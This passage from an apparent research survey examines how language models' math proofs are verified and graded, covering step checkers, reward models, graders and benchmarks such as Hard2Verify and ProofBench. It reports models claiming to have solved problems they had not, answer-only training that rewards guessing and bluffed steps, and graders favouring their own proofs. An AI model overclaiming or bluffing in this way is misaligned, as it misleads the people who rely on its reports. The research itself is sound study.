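Logical errors were the most common. For instance, o3-mini often skipped an essential step by calling it trivial. The models also almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not.

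### Whether the difference is shrinking

Answer and proof accuracy can only be compared fairly on the same problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) used 112 problems from answer-only contests and had human judges mark the proofs in solutions with correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. On these problems, o3 did worse than o4-mini, the reverse of their order on IneqMath. The drop therefore depends on the problems and the marking as well as on the model.

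The best models of 2026 lose much less when their justifications are checked too. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tested models on 382 contest problems and counted a solution only if its answer was correct and its justification complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 93.4% of the problems and GPT-5.4 on 86.3%. A correct answer can therefore have come with a rejected justification on at most 6.6% of the problems for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13.7% for GPT-5.4. The true figures could be a few points higher, because the model that checked the justifications was somewhat lenient. In a sample of 200 solutions, it wrongly accepted 10 and wrongly rejected 3.

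In the same sample, the problem still appears common among weaker models. Checking the answer alone gave the same result as GPT-5.4's verdict on the full proof for only 73.0% of the solutions. A valid proof rarely ends in a wrong answer, so most of the 54 disagreements must be correct answers with flawed proofs. Across the 13 main models, an average of 54% of solutions passed both checks. If the sample was typical, roughly one in three correct answers lacked a valid proof.

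Some of these flaws may be in the writing rather than the reasoning. When Petrov and colleagues told models to keep their proofs as short as possible, the median model's score fell by 10.9 points, because models left out essential steps or stated them without proof. A model that omits a step may still be able to supply it when asked.

Even a high score for proofs doesn't show how a model handles a false statement, because contests ask for proofs only of true ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* alters results from recent research papers to make them false and asks models to prove them. A model passes if it notices the falsehood or admits that it has no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, passed only 37.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 reached 71.7%, but many other models scored below 20%.

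### Why rewarding answers can reward guessing

Training on final answers is attractive because a developer can check an answer without showing the model how to reach it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. But a lucky guess earns the same reward as a derivation, so training reinforces both equally. If a problem is too hard for the model to derive the answer, only guesses can earn a reward. On IneqMath's relation questions, a random choice is right one time in six, and always choosing the most common option is right 26% of the time.

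Models can also guess well when there are many possible answers. Mang and colleagues made their small model answer without writing any reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems. For problems where its full solutions had contained a miracle step, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% where they had contained other faults. The researchers suspect the model had memorised some answers from its training text, but the evidence is only a correlation.

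Training on final answers can reward habits that spoil a proof. Petrov and colleagues report in *Proof or Bluff?* that models spotted a pattern in small cases and asserted that it held in general. This is often good enough when only a number is checked. Many models also boxed a final answer, as they had in training, on problems that had no such answer. On one problem, QwQ correctly found that every even number was a solution, then boxed only the number 2.

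Rewarding the reasoning can reduce these faults. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, one with rewards for correct answers and the other with scores for the whole solution, based on a list of criteria for each problem. They then gave each copy 1,024 attempts at every problem of the 2024 AIME:

| Training reward | Problems with at least one correct answer | Problems with at least one valid solution |
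|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Whole solution | 83.9% | 62.6% |

The number of miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, although errors that did not affect the answer became more common as the solutions grew longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the grader, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger model rather than changing what was rewarded.

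### Theorems with no answer to compare

Many theorems do not allow even an imperfect reward of this kind. Four of the six problems at the 2025 USAMO state the result to be proved, so there is no final answer to check. Another asks which of two players wins a game, and a random guess would be right half the time. The remaining problem asks for all numbers k with a certain property. The answer is the even numbers, which a model could guess after trying a few small values.

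Rewriting a theorem as a question, as Sheng and colleagues did with inequalities, often makes the answer too easy to find. One of the USAMO problems is to prove that a point C is the midpoint of a segment XY. If the problem were instead to find the ratio of XC to CY, a model could get the answer, 1, by calculating a single example. Another problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Rewritten as a question, it would need only a yes or no, and a verifier would still have to read the argument to know whether the model had proved anything.

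## Finding the first wrong step

A step checker either labels every step of a solution as right or wrong, or identifies only the first wrong step. Someone who wants to repair a solution needs to know where the first error is, which a mark for the whole solution doesn't show.

A solution can be divided into steps in different ways. Researchers often start a new step at every blank line, but some models put blank lines between fragments of a sentence while others write long paragraphs. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B divide each solution into logically complete steps instead.

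One of their problems asks for the whole number n from 0 to 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. A small model's solution begins like this:

- Step 0. Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1. Since 568 − 360 = 208, cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2. Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Step 3. Since cos(−θ) = cos θ, cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

Step 2 is the first wrong step. Cosine does have this symmetry, but it gives cos θ = cos(360° − θ), so the answer is 360 − 208 = 152.

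Step 3 is harder to label because it applies a true identity to a wrong number. Pandit and colleagues would mark it wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as a step checker, told it not to mark a step wrong for reasoning validly from an earlier wrong result. Both rules make step 2 the first error, because no mistake comes before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids the dispute by labelling the opening parts of a solution instead of single steps. Steps 0 to 1 contain no error, but steps 0 to 2 and every longer part do. The first error is therefore well defined, although it isn't always the one that makes the solution fail.

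### Reward models and critics

Two kinds of model can find the first wrong step. One kind, the process reward model, is trained to give each step a numerical score based on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. Researchers choose a threshold, and the first step to score below it counts as the first error. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.20 and 0.60 for the steps above would give the verdict 2.

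A generative critic is a language model prompted to write out a judgement. On the cosine problem, the critic QwQ-32B-Preview tried the false identity at θ = 30°, found that the two sides had opposite signs, and returned 2.

Training reward models requires many labelled steps. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes the main human-labelled collection, PRM800K, which has over 800,000 labels. A step gets 1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is correct but doesn't help much, and −1 if it is wrong. A cheaper method, used for the reward model Math-Shepherd, estimates how likely a solver is to reach the correct final answer from a given step.

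Zheng and colleagues see two flaws in the cheaper method. The estimate depends on which model does the solving, and a wrong step can still lead to the right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, their annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

ProcessBench, published in December 2024, compared the two kinds of checker. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems from four public datasets. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% for lack of agreement, so the benchmark leaves out cases that divide experts. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on where the first error was only 48% of the time.

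The scores below are balanced F1. A verdict on a flawed solution counts as right only if the checker names the right step.

| Checker | Type | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Reward model | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Reward model | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Reward model | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
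| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Critic | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the best critics beat existing reward models, especially on hard problems, partly because critics can reason before giving a verdict. But the reward models were small, and the winning critics were mostly much larger. Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on human step labels. The resulting reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, scored 56.5, while the original model scored only 19.9 as a critic.

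Reward models soon improved. In May 2025 Pala and colleagues listed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at 73.5 on ProcessBench, above GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview but below o1-mini. Their reward model reached 69.5 with about a quarter as much training data as the Qwen model. It first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or contradicts earlier steps, then uses those predictions to score the step. When error prediction and scoring were not separated, its score on PRMBench, a benchmark built largely from errors inserted into correct solutions, fell from 67.7 to 64.9.

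A single model can also do the work of the two kinds of checker. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the outcome. Training rewards only the final verdict, so the training data needs no step labels.

### Hard2Verify

By late 2025, models could easily detect that a ProcessBench solution contained an error. *OPV* (2025) reports scores above 90% for most models that reason at length, though most open ones still had trouble locating the error. The benchmark's solutions came from older models, which make more elementary mistakes.

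Pandit and colleagues published Hard2Verify in October 2025 to test checkers on better solutions. They took 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and other competitions and collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing badly formatted responses left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a checker can't rely on a memorized final answer.

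Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. An average solution took 90 minutes to mark and 63 to review. Their instructions were strict:

- If a step uses a theorem, the annotator must confirm that all its conditions hold.
- If a step says that a second case follows "by a similar argument", the annotator must check that it does.
- If a proof omits a case, the step that states the conclusion is wrong.

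The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong. The published acceptance rates imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions had no errors. Of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions, 4 had no errors, even though more than half of its steps were correct.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 checkers. Here are the results for eight of them, in percent:

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, every step | Balanced F1, first error |
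|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.8 | 15.3 | 26.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 2.5 |

The checkers differ far more in how many wrong steps they reject than in how many correct steps they accept. GPT-4.1's two rates can be calculated from its balanced accuracy of 56.17, which is their average, and its balanced F1 of 24.66, which is their harmonic mean. The rates are 98.24 and 14.10.

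GPT-4.1 accepted about 1,061 of the 1,080 correct steps, but also about 670 of the 780 wrong ones. Of the steps it accepted, 61% were correct, compared with 58% of all steps, so its approval is very weak evidence that a step is correct.

On the first-error task, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on Hard2Verify, an even larger drop than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's. It found the first wrong step in only 2 of Hard2Verify's 158 flawed solutions.

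Several differences between the benchmarks could explain these falls. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, found that solutions in Hard2Verify average about 2,000 tokens, compared with about 760 for solutions to the olympiad problems in ProcessBench. They also note that ProcessBench's problems had been public for years, so checkers may have seen them during training. Hard2Verify has stronger solvers and stricter marking. Because all of these differences occur together, the comparison can't show how much each one matters.

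Hard2Verify also clarifies the earlier comparison of reward models with critics. The best critics score much higher than the reward models, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 37.3 on the first-error task, against 16.4 for Qwen2.5-72B, a critic of the same size and generation. The 7B versions score 32.5 and 16.0 respectively. Most of the critics that do well were trained to reason at length, and even the small Qwen3-8B reaches 34.3, close to the 72B reward model. Long reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the ability to write a critique. The reward models' scores are rough, however, because Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to set each threshold and, judging by the rates for the Qwen models, tested on the other 100, of which only 18 were correct.

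### Results from 2026

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was no better at labelling steps than GPT-5. Wang and colleagues gave it the original Hard2Verify prompt and it scored 85.3, against GPT-5's 85.8. The 95% margin of error for such scores is about three points. They then used their own prompt, which asks for a list of specific defects, to test several models:

| Checker | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1, every step |
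|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.0 | 59.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.5 | 55.5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5 | 50.3 | 65.4 |

The scores of 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro don't show that the newer model is a worse checker, because the prompts differ. GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.6 with the original prompt but between 65.4 and 69.3 in four runs with the new one, while GPT-5.4 lost only 1.4 points. Under the new prompt, the model must drop any complaint that it can't tie to a specific claim, so it may leave some real errors unreported.

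Small models still struggle to find the first wrong step. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activity to make it check better. With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 72.3 on ProcessBench, but its reasoning version scored only 33.4 on Hard2Verify.

Locating an error also remains harder than detecting one. *FaithSieve* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad proofs, 197 of them flawed, using a method that gives the model formal evidence about the proof. The model accepted 8 flawed proofs and rejected 14 sound ones. It rejected the other 189 flawed proofs, or 96%, but named the wrong step in 43 of them. It therefore found the first error in 146 of the 197 flawed proofs, or 74%.

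*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in newer models by requiring the checker to correctly locate and explain the error. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a balanced F1 of only 65.1. Scores were substantially higher when only the verdict counted, so some correct verdicts came with a faulty explanation.

Errors are even harder to find in research papers, partly because the steps aren't numbered. For *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with the findings from eight runs combined, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the 109 known errors. It also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real but undisclosed.

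They then used 16 AI-written solutions to research problems, in which expert referees had described 24 distinct errors. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of them. This rose to 66%, a gain of only about three errors, when a model first rewrote each proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. With either method, about three quarters of the reported errors were real.

Models' working notes are also difficult to check because they contain false starts as well as mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning traces in mathematics, science and programming. The model's balanced F1 was 61.8, and only 17% of the sections it flagged were ones annotators had marked as wrong or useless.

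### Prompts, longer reasoning and votes

Someone who needs only the first error can ask a model for it directly, or ask the model to label every step and take the first one labelled "wrong". Pandit and colleagues tried both. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6 and GPT-4.1's from 21.3 to 11.9. They suggest that labelling every step forces closer inspection, which helps only models that can judge the steps. They advise testing both prompts on any new checker.

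Pandit and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in three models, and all three did better with longer reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest, and GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 59.7 to 70.9. By contrast, having GPT-OSS-20B make as many as 16 short judgements of each step and taking the majority vote made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues argue that because each step depends on the one before, a checker gains more from longer reasoning than from several short judgements.

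Results from Wang and colleagues point to the voting rule as another cause. Three separate runs of GPT-OSS-120B each caught between 52% and 55% of the wrong steps:

| How the three runs are combined | Wrong steps caught | Flagged steps that are wrong | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run alone | 52–55% | 85–87% | 67.3–69.3 |
| Flag a step if most runs flag it | 52.4% | 87.2% | 67.4 |
| Flag a step if any run flags it | 74.1% | 80.8% | 80.2 |
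| Let the runs debate their findings | 78.6% | 80.8% | 82.3 |

The checker's main fault is missing errors. Pooling the findings of all three runs keeps an error that only one run found, while a majority vote discards it. If the runs missed errors independently, pooling would catch about 90% of the wrong steps. It caught 74%, so all three runs tend to miss some of the same errors.

Pooling can also be cheap. The three runs and their debate cost $12.35 for the 200 solutions, while a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

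Every extra run can also add false alarms. With eight pooled runs of GPT-5.4 mini, Barkallah and colleagues caught about 90% of Hard2Verify's wrong steps. When they rewrote the proofs as blocks before checking them, they caught about as many wrong steps but flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

Another remedy is to check each reported error separately. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that finding an error requires searching the whole solution, while confirming a proposed error requires checking only one claim. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68 at separating valid from invalid solutions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.90 at judging whether a proposed error was real and serious. Because the first score was measured on solutions and the second on proposed errors, the difference is only a rough measure of how much easier confirmation is.

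A critic's explanation can also help a model correct its work. Wang and colleagues had several models check 1,920 attempts by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super at problems from the 2026 AIME, then asked Nemotron to retry the 877 attempts with reported defects. Of its new answers, 71.2% were correct when it was told only which steps were suspect, and 76.2% when it also received a description of each defect and its severity. A reward model that only scores each step can't supply such a description.

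### A model's own mistakes

Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's solutions and their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85% of those in GPT-5's. GPT-5's acceptance rate varied less from one model's solutions to another's.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. At least part of the cause must be that those errors are hard to spot, because GPT-5 also had its lowest rejection rate on them. Bias towards its own work may also contribute. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch for all three checkers, including Claude Sonnet 4 itself, which missed many errors in the stronger models' solutions.

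A developer choosing a checker should therefore test it on solutions from the model it will judge. A high rejection rate on Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes would be a poor guide to how many of Gemini 2.5 Pro's the same checker would catch.

### Solve rates and verification rates

Pandit and colleagues also used these self-checks to test whether verifying is easier than solving. For each solution, they compared the share of steps the model had written correctly (the solve rate) with the share it later judged accurately (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. They concluded that verifying tends to be easier, and that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the best solvers.

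Comparing the solve rate with the verification rate doesn't support that conclusion, because the two have different chance levels. A model that accepts every step it wrote, without reading any of them, always gets a verification rate equal to its solve rate. For example, if it writes ten steps and six are correct, its solve rate is 60%. Accepting all ten labels the six correct steps correctly and the four wrong ones incorrectly, so its verification rate is also 60%.

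To exceed it, the checker only has to catch more wrong steps than it rejects correct ones. If s is the solve rate, a the share of correct steps accepted and r the share of wrong steps rejected, then

verification rate = s × a + (1 − s) × r,

and this is greater than s whenever (1 − s) × r is greater than s × (1 − a).

Even very weak checkers meet this condition. In Hard2Verify, 58.1% of the solution steps are correct. GPT-4.1 caught about 110 wrong steps and rejected about 19 correct ones, which gives it a verification rate of 63.0%. Llama-3.3-70B missed 90% of the wrong steps and still has a rate of 61.4%. Neither model wrote the solutions, but the same arithmetic applies when a model checks its own work. A model can therefore have a verification rate a few points above its solve rate and be almost unable to find errors.

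A solver has no similar shortcut, since writing steps at random would almost never produce a correct olympiad proof. Subtracting a chance level from each rate would not make the rates comparable, because a given gain in writing correct steps may differ in difficulty from the same gain in labelling them. Other studies compare proving and grading on whole proofs, but they too must account for what a checker can score without checking the proofs.

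GPT-5 rejected 79% of the wrong steps and only 6% of the correct ones. This shows real checking ability, because a checker that guessed at random or always gave the same verdict would reject both kinds of step at about the same rate. Pandit and colleagues observe that the ranking of the checkers roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a checker may need a certain level of solving ability before it can find errors at all. The ranking therefore gives little support to the idea that a weaker model would be enough.

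## Grading a whole proof

A proof grader has to judge how serious faults are as well as find them. On a seven-point scale, a proof with one wrong step can lose a single point or all seven, depending on how much of the argument still holds without that step. A proof can also lose points for something its author left out.

### From proof to mark

The second problem of the 2025 USAMO concerns a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every factor of a certain lower degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero, and contestants must prove that the polynomial has a root that isn't real. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. The marking scheme that Ma and colleagues print for this problem follows it step by step:

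| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to the case n = k + 1 | 1 |
| Remove one root at a time to get n factors. Each has a zero in one of n − 2 inner positions, so two of them share a position | 2 |
| Remove both of those roots and show that the remaining polynomial has two neighbouring zero coefficients | 2 |
| Show that such a polynomial cannot have only real, distinct roots | 2 |

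A proof that stops after the second part gets at most 3 points, and one with a flawed final part gets at most 5. A proof loses 1 point for small gaps. For example, the third part subtracts two equations and divides by the difference between two roots, so a proof loses a point if it never uses the fact that the roots differ.

A grader compares the proof with this list, adds up the points, applies the limits and gives a mark with reasons. Grading is hardest when a valid proof takes a different route, because its steps match nothing on the list. Ma and colleagues told their human graders to treat the scheme as a guide and to give full credit for valid alternatives.

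Anyone building an automatic grader must choose a model and decide whether to give it a reference solution, a marking scheme, both or neither. They must also decide whether it returns a mark or only a pass or fail, and whether to use one judgement or combine several. In the experiments in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, for instance, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each mark a proof out of 7 without a reference solution, and a further procedure reconciles their marks.

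### How far experts agree

Experts disagree about marks too, so their level of agreement is a realistic standard for automatic graders. Ma and colleagues employed five graders with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. The graders first practised together and agreed on rules for unusual cases. When more than one grader marked the same proof, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

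Ospanov and colleagues had two annotators grade Trojan-Bench(H), their set of 48 solutions with planted errors. The annotators gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and came within one point of each other on 85%. Their marks differed by 0.62 points on average, and their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.76. On 50 other solutions, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had planted the errors, two experts never differed by more than one point, yet their QWK was only 0.78. QWKs from different sets of proofs are therefore hard to compare.

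Agreement is higher when experts only have to decide whether a proof is right or wrong. Ospanov and colleagues cite 90.4% agreement from the Open Proof Corpus.

### What a marking scheme adds

ProofBench, the test set of Ma and colleagues, contains 435 proofs by three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1), which each attempted 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, about 85% of which the experts considered reasonable. The experts complained that the schemes often gave points for merely stating a lemma, and that they followed the official solution too closely, whereas a human author might reward any partial result according to its strength.

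Ma and colleagues then had six models mark the proofs. The table shows how far each model's marks were from the experts' on average, in points:

| Grader | No aids | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
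| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme made all six models more generous, which helped only o3. With the scheme alone, o3's grades were 0.38 points too low on average, and adding the solution brought this error close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades were already 0.15 points too high on average, and adding the solution increased this to 0.63.

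Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the aids, but this is true only if the comparison includes GPT-4o, the one model in the table that doesn't reason at length. With both aids, the other five models' errors differ by at most 0.41 points, while the aids together reduced each model's error by at least 0.54 points.

Without aids, graders have trouble telling how much progress a proof makes. Removing the aids moved o3's scores towards the middle of the scale. The model gave 1.7 points more to proofs worth 0 to 2 points, and 0.8 points less to proofs worth 5 to 7.

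Part of the benefit comes from learning the experts' conventions, since the experts used the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks moved further from the experts', even though the same model and prompt had produced both schemes. A developer who writes a scheme for a new problem will probably see somewhat larger errors than those in the table.

### ProofGrader

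The best grader in these tests, ProofGrader, is o3 with both aids and permission to credit alternative solutions. It marks each proof five times and takes the median. Its average error was 0.926 points, compared with 0.98 for a typical single run, so repetition helped only a little. Its marks were within one point of the experts' marks 77.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another about ten percentage points more often. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because only 41% of the proofs had marks from more than one expert.

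More elaborate procedures helped weaker models but made o3 less accurate. When graders had to list a proof's errors before marking it, o4-mini's average grading error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. Instructions to follow the scheme rigidly had the same mixed effect. They probably stop a strong model from working out for itself how the scheme applies to an unusual proof.

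Ma and colleagues also examined 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs were off by two points or more. ProofGrader sometimes gave credit to proofs that imitated the structure of the marking scheme but rested on a false claim. Such undeserved credit matters most when developers train on the marks. At other times ProofGrader was too harsh, deducting twice for one flaw or penalising an early slip that the rest of the proof didn't depend on.

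Graders may also favour their own work. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and o3's 0.09 points too low. But DeepSeek-R1 also marked Gemini's proofs 0.96 points too high, and o3 graded them more leniently than any others. So some of the excess must come from Gemini's proofs themselves, which seem to look better than they are.

### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

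Developers often want a grader to pick the best of several attempts, and a grader can do this well even if its individual marks are imprecise. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts marked all 464. Each automatic grader then selected one proof per problem:

| Who chooses | Average expert mark of the chosen proofs |
|---|---|
| A naive binary grader (correct or incorrect) | 2.48 |
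| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| Human experts | 4.62 |

ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the difference between the binary grader and the experts, since (4.14 − 2.48)/(4.62 − 2.48) = 0.78.

The binary grader's main weakness is that it cannot rank proofs that get the same verdict, which matters a great deal on hard problems. If the best available proofs average 4.62 points, at most 19 of the 29 problems can have a proof worth full marks. On the other ten or more, even a perfect binary grader would reject all 16 attempts and have to choose at random, while a grader that assigns points could still identify the attempt that got furthest.

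The comparison does not isolate the effect of the scale, because ProofGrader also combines five judgements. A higher average mark doesn't necessarily mean more correct proofs. Choosing a proof marked 5 over one marked 1 raises the average as much as choosing a 7 over a 3, but only the second choice yields a complete proof.

Ma and colleagues also had o3 compare proofs directly. In one version it compared every pair, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 proofs, and in another it ran a knockout tournament, which takes 15. Both methods selected worse proofs than ProofGrader did with 80 separate judgements.

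### Single marks and averages

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* tests a proof grader called ProofAutoGrader, which is Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and guidelines for each problem. It marked 840 proofs by 14 public models, and its average mark for each model correlated closely with the experts' average. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect linear relationship) was 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. On 170 internal Google systems, it was 0.87.

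The second test, IMO-GradingBench, contains 1,000 expert-marked proofs of the advanced problems. The model being tested sorts each proof into one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. o3 had the highest accuracy, at 54.0%. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 50.2% but had the smallest average error, about 1.3 points, so its mistakes tended to be less severe.

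One reason for the difference is that the graders on IMO-GradingBench received only the problem and the proof. The other is that averaging reduces random errors. Suppose a grader is typically off by two points on each proof, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If these errors are independent, the average over 30 proofs will typically be off by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. The public models' true averages on the advanced problems ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points, so errors of this size leave much of the ranking intact. A constant error also doesn't affect a correlation, so a grader that gave every proof exactly one point too many would still have a correlation of 1 with the true marks.

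ProofAutoGrader is much better suited to ranking models than to judging a single proof. It sometimes missed large logical errors and sometimes graded correct but unconventional solutions too harshly. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* therefore uses human marks for its main results.

### Proofs with planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues made Trojan-Bench(H) from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. They picked a target mark at random and introduced errors until the solution deserved that mark under the marking scheme. The most common of the 71 errors were logical gaps (27) and misapplied theorems (18).

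The limits given earlier, a QWK below 0.70 with both aids and at most 0.53 without them, held even when Ospanov and colleagues combined 16 judgements. The aids helped less consistently than they had on ProofBench. These are average QWKs for single judgements:

| Grader | Both aids | No aids |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
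| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Three of these models did worse with the aids. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the reference solution and made up claims about it. The design of the test may also contribute, because a damaged proof still closely resembles the reference solution, and a careless grader may mistake the resemblance for correctness. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.5 both gave about 1.9 points too many on average when they had the aids.

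This is also a reason to doubt that the results carry over to ordinary proofs. When a model fails to solve a problem, it often follows a strategy that could never work, and a grader with a reference solution may notice that more easily than one altered line. Planted errors are a harder test of close reading, but they don't show how often graders would meet such errors in practice.

The sample is also small, at 48solutions. At that size, an ordinary correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.82, and QWK should be about as uncertain. The true uncertainty is larger, because the solutions come from only six problems. The order of the models in the table is therefore unreliable. The difference between models and experts is clearer in average error, where the two annotators differed by 0.62 points and the best model's single judgements were off by 1.36. The newest models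 in the test date from April 2026, so later ones may come closer to the experts.

Ospanov and colleagues also propose a grading method, MABGrader, based on the idea that defending or attacking a given mark is easier than choosing one. A model first writes the best case it can for each mark from 0 to 7. The same model, now acting as judge, repeatedly picks a mark and rates how fair its justification is. A standard rule for such choices, from what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem, selects the mark with the highest value of

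average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t/N),

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the judge has already rated that mark, and c sets how much the rule favours marks with few ratings. The method thus spends most of its effort on the plausible marks. In the experiments it ran for 16 rounds, but the first eight go to rating each mark once, which leaves only eight for deciding among the best candidates.

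| Model | ProofGrader's prompt, majority of 16 | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

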